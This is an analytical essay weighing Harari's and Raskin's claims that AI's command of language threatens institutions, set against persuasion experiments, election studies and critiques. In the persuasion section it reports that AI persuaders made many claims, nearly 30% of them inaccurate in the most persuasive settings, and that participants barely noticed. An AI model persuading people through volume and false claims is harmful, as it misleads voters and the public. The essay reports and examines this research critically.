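The talk's evidence of speed was a 2021 forecasting contest with $30,000 in prizes. Raskin said, correctly, that the forecasters expected AI to reach 52% on competition mathematics in four years, and that it passed 50% in less than one. Jacob Steinhardt, the Berkeley computer scientist who commissioned the forecasts, reported in 2022 that Google's Minerva had solved 50.3% of the problems by June of that year. The forecasters had expected about 13% by then.

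This shows that skilled forecasters badly underestimated progress, but it does little to explain why. To make Minerva, Google further trained a large language model on scientific papers and web pages containing mathematics. The model wrote out its reasoning, and the researchers took the most common answer from many attempts. These techniques came from work on text, with no obvious contribution from vision or speech.

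The same contest included a question on how well image classifiers resist small, deliberate changes to a picture. Progress was slightly slower than forecast. If the merger had sped up every field, the forecasters should have underestimated progress here too. One result can't settle the matter, but this one counts against Raskin's explanation.

Raskin also expected AI to reach expert level on probably all such tests in 2023. The best models passed 90% on these problems in 2024, so his prediction was about a year early but much closer than the forecasters'. By 2026, AI systems had moved on from competition problems to conjectures no one had proved.

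### LeCun's objection

Yann LeCun, who won a Turing Award for his work on neural networks, agrees that the industry has converged but thinks it has chosen the wrong approach. "They're all digging the same trench," he said at Davos in January 2026, according to Kahn (2026) in *AI luminaries at Davos clash over how close human-level intelligence really is*. LeCun argued that language models have succeeded "because language is easy". They can pass the bar exam and write code, but there are still no domestic robots and no cars that drive themselves everywhere. He believes machines need a world model, which predicts the consequences of actions. He has founded a company to build one from video, so he has a commercial interest in the argument. But Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind and has reason to defend language models, also said that human-level AI may need "one or two more breakthroughs".

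LeCun's examples count against Raskin's claim, because if any advance in one field had become an advance in all of them, robots should have improved about as fast as chatbots. Some advances have carried over to robots. In 2023 Google DeepMind's RT-2 represented a robot's movements as text tokens and learned from them together with pictures and text from the web. It succeeded in 62% of unfamiliar situations, compared with 32% for its predecessor. In January 2026 the robot maker Figure showed a humanoid unloading and reloading a dishwasher for four minutes without human control. That was the company's own demonstration in a single kitchen, and household robots remain far behind software.

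LeCun's argument has held up less well for software agents. He said he could not imagine building agentic systems that can't predict what their actions will do. Companies have since built increasingly capable agents on language models, and Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, report that the abilities relevant to AI research are also becoming harder to measure. Perhaps the models learn enough about consequences from text and code. Mistakes in software are also easier to recover from, because an agent can run a program, read the error message and try again, while a robot that drops a glass cannot undo it. Robots also have no supply of data comparable to the internet's text, and a shared network design does not provide one.

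## Harari's argument that language is civilization's operating system

Harari's argument doesn't depend on robots catching up. In his April 2023 talk at the Frontiers Forum, *AI And The Future Of Humanity*, Harari (2023) said people had assumed that a machine would have to become conscious, or learn to move around the physical world, before it could threaten humanity. He thought AI was far from both and needed neither. His reasoning has four steps:

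1. Laws, money, gods and nations exist through language.
2. AI now produces language better than the average person.
3. Whoever produces the language can reshape whatever rests on it.
4. AI can therefore endanger civilization without consciousness and without robots.

Harari said human rights are "not inscribed in our DNA"; people created them by telling stories and writing laws. Banknotes are worthless paper, given value only by the stories bankers and finance ministers tell. He also cited QAnon, an American conspiracy movement whose followers treat anonymous online posts as scripture. As far as he knew, people had written all of those posts and bots had only spread them. Like those bots, a printing press can only spread what people write, whereas AI can create a new book.

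Raskin had credited Harari with saying that non-humans last created myths at the advent of religion. But Harari told the Frontiers audience that religions have always claimed a non-human intelligence wrote their holy books, and that "this was never true before". On that view, AI would be the first such author.

His wording also grew stronger within weeks. The joint essay of March 2023 said that AI "can now hack" the operating system of civilization. His late-April essay for *The Economist*, *Yuval Noah Harari argues that AI has hacked the operating system*, said that AI "has thereby hacked" it. The later wording implies that AI has already used this ability, while most of the evidence since then concerns the ability itself.

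### Words, acceptance and force

The philosopher John Searle's *The Construction of Social Reality* (1995) gives an influential account of how money and laws exist. Searle distinguished facts that hold whatever anyone believes, such as the existence of a mountain, from institutional facts, such as the fact that a banknote is money. He gave institutional facts the formula "X counts as Y in context C." For example, a piece of printed paper (X) counts as money (Y) in the United States (C). Searle agreed that language is essential to such facts, since nothing about the paper itself makes it money. But X counts as Y only while people collectively accept that it does.

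Shared acceptance of something like money is harder to change than one person's opinion. If a chatbot convinces one woman that the dollar is a fiction, she can still buy bread with it, because the baker takes dollars, and he takes them because his suppliers do. To end that acceptance, the chatbot would have to change many people's minds at once, along with what they expect of one another.

On 9 March 2023 alone, customers moved to withdraw $42 billion from Silicon Valley Bank, as alarm spread partly through messages among investors and company founders. Harari could fairly count this as evidence for his view, since words set off the run. But the bank was already weak, having just announced a $1.8 billion loss on its investments, and the US government had to guarantee the deposits to contain the panic.

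Harari says less about these other supports. People need dollars partly because the US government demands taxes in dollars and can punish those who don't pay. His examples of "extremely capable storytellers", Sam Bankman-Fried, Elizabeth Holmes and Bernie Madoff, all raised fortunes on a story. Bankman-Fried and Madoff failed when customers asked for more money than there was, Holmes failed because her blood tests didn't work, and courts sent all three to prison.

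In *Yuval Noah Harari on Donald Trump's Core Delusion*, an interview for the *New York Times*, Klein (2026) played Harari a clip of a White House official saying that force and power govern the world. Harari replied that if brute force were the only human reality, people would still live in small bands of hunter-gatherers, because large groups need trust. This is a good argument that large groups need more than force, but it doesn't show that language is sufficient.

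In 2022, Darshana Narayanan, who coined the label "science populist", raised a broader doubt about Harari's method in *The Dangerous Populist Science of Yuval Noah Harari*, an essay for *Current Affairs*. She argued that he sacrifices accuracy for storytelling, and one of her examples was his statement in *Sapiens* that all apes and monkeys have vocal languages. Narayanan, who had studied marmoset calls for a decade, answered that monkeys have no rule-bound system of symbols and so no language. Her essay predates the operating-system claim and doesn't address it, but the habit she described is relevant because Harari now uses "language" to cover images and sounds as well as words, and in 2026 he told Klein that AI is "language liberating itself".

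### What the persuasion experiments found

Harari's argument depends most on the step from producing language to reshaping institutions, and persuasion is the part of that step that researchers can measure most easily. *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025) reports three experiments with 76,977 British adults. Participants rated their agreement with a political statement from 0 to 100, chatted with one of 19 language models instructed to persuade them, and rated it again. Compared with a control group that had no persuasive conversation, opinion moved by 9.4 points in the average condition. The researchers estimated that the best combination of model, prompt and training would move it by 15.9 points, or 26.5 among people who had disagreed at the start. Conversation was 41% to 52% more persuasive than a written message from the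 same model. In a follow-up of the GPT-4o conversations, 36% to 42% of the effect remained after a month.

Candidates are a harder test of AI persuasion than policies. Hause Lin and colleagues ran that test in *Persuading Voters Using Human-AI Dialogues* (2025). According to Vargiu and Nai (2025), in *AI chatbots can persuade voters*, more than 2,300 Americans exchanged three rounds of messages with a model that argued for Kamala Harris or Donald Trump. Support for the model's candidate rose by around 2 to 3 points on a 100-point scale, and about a third of that lasted a month. Vargiu and Nai say political advertising changes vote choice by less than one percentage point, although votes and ratings are different measures. A similar experiment on a Massachusetts ballot measure to legalise psychedelic drugs produced double-digit shifts, perhaps because people had thought less about it. Participants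 knew the AI would try to persuade them (Nature Asia, 2025), so the effects didn't depend on hiding its purpose.

The strongest support for Harari came a year later from *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026), which compared AI with several kinds of human persuader on ten British policy questions. The text conversations typically lasted 14 minutes.

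| Human persuaders | Shift in opinion (points) | AI's lead (points) |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary people | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| Top performers in a persuasion tournament | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| Professional canvassers | 6.9 | 5.9 |
| Elite debaters | 8.3 | 4.6 |
| The same debaters after coaching | 9.7 | 4.1 |

The debaters included four world champions. They chose the topics, did about eight hours of paid research and competed for prizes of up to £1,000. Harari had claimed only that AI surpassed the average person at language, so he was too cautious on this measure.

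Raskin had predicted something close to this result. According to The Singju Post, he imagined a system called AlphaPersuade that would practise persuasion against itself, as DeepMind's AlphaGo had practised the board game Go, until it was "better than any known human". The outcome came true for text conversations, but by a different method, since the 2026 study used general-purpose models prompted to supply information. The 2025 study came nearer to AlphaPersuade, using a second model to pick the most persuasive of at least 12 replies. This added 2.3 points for open models but only 0.6 for commercial ones.

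The way the AI won doesn't fit Harari's account well. He expected AI to exploit "the weaknesses, biases and addictions of the human mind" and to adapt its messages as it got to know each person. In the 2025 experiments, giving the models information about the participant added less than half a point. *Testing theories of political persuasion using AI* (Argyle, Busby and colleagues, 2025) likewise found that tailored messages were not clearly more persuasive than a generic one. Telling a model to supply facts also worked better than telling it to use stories. In 2026 the AI made about 37 checkable claims per conversation. When limited to the length and speed of human messages, it made about 12 and did no better than the coached debaters. Much of its advantage seems to come from writing far more, far faster, than a person can.

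This is less sinister than a machine that knows everyone's secrets, but still worrying. In the 2026 study, the total number of claims predicted persuasion better than the number of accurate claims, and participants could barely tell when a persuader was making things up. In the most persuasive settings of the 2025 study, nearly 30% of the AI's claims were inaccurate.

Most of the effect also fades. When Hackenburg and colleagues contacted participants from the 2026 study again after five to ten months, the AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect was no longer detectable. Conversations with AI had also raised donations to Save the Children by about 21 pence out of a £1 bonus, compared with about 7 pence for professional canvassers, but neither had a detectable effect on a new donation decision four and a half months later. A two-point shift in a policy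 opinion is a real effect, but it is a much smaller change than people ceasing to accept a currency or a court.

### Attention is scarce

These experiments paid people to take part, so they did not test whether people would listen otherwise. In *Misinformation reloaded?* (2023), Felix Simon, Sacha Altay and Hugo Mercier argued that false content was already plentiful and that most people saw little of it. They thought demand was the limit, so making false content easier to produce would change little. An Econlib reader made the same point in May 2023, commenting on Pierre Lemieux's post about Harari's essay: "Attention is scarce, not text." He asked how a bot would begin a conversation with him. Another reader answered that scammers already do this with "wrong number" text messages, then spend weeks or months building trust.

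Multiplying the share of voters reached by the effect on each gives a rough estimate of the average shift across an electorate. If a campaign got 2% of voters to spend 14 minutes with its chatbot, a 12.9-point effect would move the average by about a quarter of a point (0.02 × 12.9 = 0.26). Some months later, 1.9 points of that effect would remain, and the average shift would be about 0.04 points.

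In their 2026 paper, Hackenburg and colleagues accept much of this objection and write that exposure may matter more than persuasiveness. But they note that hundreds of millions of people talk to chatbots every week, some about politics. Someone who has asked a chatbot a question is already paying attention. In this case, the power belongs less to anonymous propagandists than to the few companies that decide which positions their models will argue for. Distrust may limit that power. *Perceived political bias in large language models reduces persuasive abilities* reports that ChatGPT was less persuasive about economic misconceptions when people thought it was politically biased.

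### The election forecasts

Raskin told his audience that "2024 will be the last human election". He meant that people might remain as figureheads, but the side with more computing power would win by using bots that build relationships with voters over years.

Studies of the 2024 elections did not find this. Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan, computer scientists at Princeton, examined 78 political deepfakes from that year's elections around the world. Half were not meant to deceive, and most of the deceptive ones could have been made cheaply without AI. The Alan Turing Institute found no evidence that AI-generated disinformation had measurably changed the US result. Neither study could have covered much of what people discuss privately with chatbots, so both are better evidence about fake videos than about bots that befriend voters. Computing power also seems less decisive than Raskin thought.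 In 2025 Hackenburg and colleagues estimated that ten times more training computation would make a model 1.6 points more persuasive, less than half the gap between two similarly sized versions of GPT-4o.

Hackenburg and colleagues note in their 2026 paper that campaigns have since reportedly begun using AI for two-way text conversations with voters, which is closer to what Raskin described. Harari and colleagues' forecast that the 2028 presidential race "might no longer be run by humans" is harder to judge, because they didn't say what running a race means. AI could well write most of the messages by then while people still choose the candidates and the strategy.

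### Companions and intimacy

Harari's own answer to the scarcity of attention is intimacy. In 2023 he said that the battle was moving "from attention to intimacy", and in 2026 he told Klein that an article might not change a person's mind but a best friend who drops hints over many months might. His early example was Blake Lemoine, an engineer whom Google fired after he claimed that its chatbot LaMDA was sentient. Harari thought the claim was probably false, but he was struck that Lemoine had risked his job for a chatbot.

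In the same interview, Harari said that people with AI friends or partners were a relatively small but growing minority. Klein pointed out that developers choose to make chatbots speak as "I", which encourages users to get attached to them. Harari thought the danger was greatest for children. At 50, he said, he would bring decades of dealing with people to a relationship with an AI. A child who spends more of each day with an AI than with parents or friends might take it as the template for later relationships, and then struggle with people who don't give the child their full attention. This worry is not a research finding, and Harari himself said that nobody knows what the consequences will be.

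The persuasion experiments can't show whether such attachment brings political influence, because they tested short conversations between strangers. Hackenburg and colleagues note that messages within existing relationships can be unusually effective, and they call for tests of whether repeated conversations sustain or compound the effect. If repeated conversations do, the fall to 1.9 points would be much less reassuring, because a companion could renew its influence every day.

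### From persuasion to legal personhood

At Davos in January 2026, Harari made the broader claim that "anything made of words will be taken over by AI," according to Digital Watch's *An Honest Conversation on AI and Humanity* (2026). He named law, books and religion, and asked what would happen to Judaism, which gives authority to words in books, once an AI became the greatest expert on those words. He made an exception for non-verbal feelings such as pain, fear and love, and said he saw no evidence that AI has them. He said that whether humans keep a place depends on how much they value those feelings and the wisdom that words cannot express.

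Irene Tracey, the neuroscientist and Oxford vice-chancellor who moderated the session, replied that people would value a robot that outran Usain Bolt less than they value Bolt. She expected to prefer Harari's books to an AI's for the same reason. Harari answered that a client might sympathise with a human financial adviser and still follow the AI that gave better advice. Both are probably right about their examples, because people watch a race partly for the runner but consult an adviser for the result.

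A court is different from both because only the judge has the authority to decide a case, even if a chatbot writes a better judgment. On Searle's account, the judge's words have force because people accept the judge's status. Even a chatbot that produces the best legal language therefore can't take over a legal system unless someone hands over the authority, whether by passing a law or by habitually signing whatever the software drafts.

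Later in his speech, Harari asked leaders whether their countries would recognise AIs as legal persons, which can own property and file lawsuits. Corporations already have this status, as do some rivers in New Zealand and certain gods in India, but humans make decisions for them, while an AI could make its own. In May he proposed to Klein that governments ban AI personhood, and he imagined a country such as Qatar admitting millions of AI companies that trade around the world. Klein objected that personhood can also create accountability by giving victims someone to sue. Harari replied that AI developers want their systems to function as persons so that the developers themselves can escape liability.

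This argument is stronger than the one from 2023. It requires only that governments and businesses find it convenient to delegate decisions to AI, not that AI persuade whole populations. It is also less fatalistic, since a legislature can refuse. But it has less to do with language, because a system that approved loans from numbers alone would raise the same problem.

### AI as a cultural technology

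Harari's central premise is that AI is an agent and not a tool. In *Large AI models are cultural and social technologies* (*Science*, 2025), Henry Farrell, Alison Gopnik, Cosma Shalizi and James Evans instead group large models with writing, print, markets and bureaucracies, as ways for people to use information that others have gathered. A language model condenses what many people have written, much as a market price condenses what many buyers and sellers know. On this view, the printing press is a good comparison after all, and the important questions are who controls the technology and who benefits from it.

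Klein put a similar idea to Harari, suggesting that AI is more like a market than an entity. Harari called this "absolutely true", but added that markets and nations have until now needed humans to understand something and make the decisions, which kept them within human limits. He said AI could remove that limit, and he expects it to build a financial system that no human understands, much as almost nobody understood the complex debt products that preceded the last financial crash.

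The view of Farrell and colleagues fits the persuasion experiments better, because people chose the topics, the side to argue and the instructions. Harari's view fits better where an AI agent works for long periods without supervision, and a proof that no one had found before is hard to describe as information other people gathered. Still, Harari's caveat concerns who makes decisions, not who produces the words. Without mastering language, markets and bureaucracies have long produced results that no one intended or fully understood.
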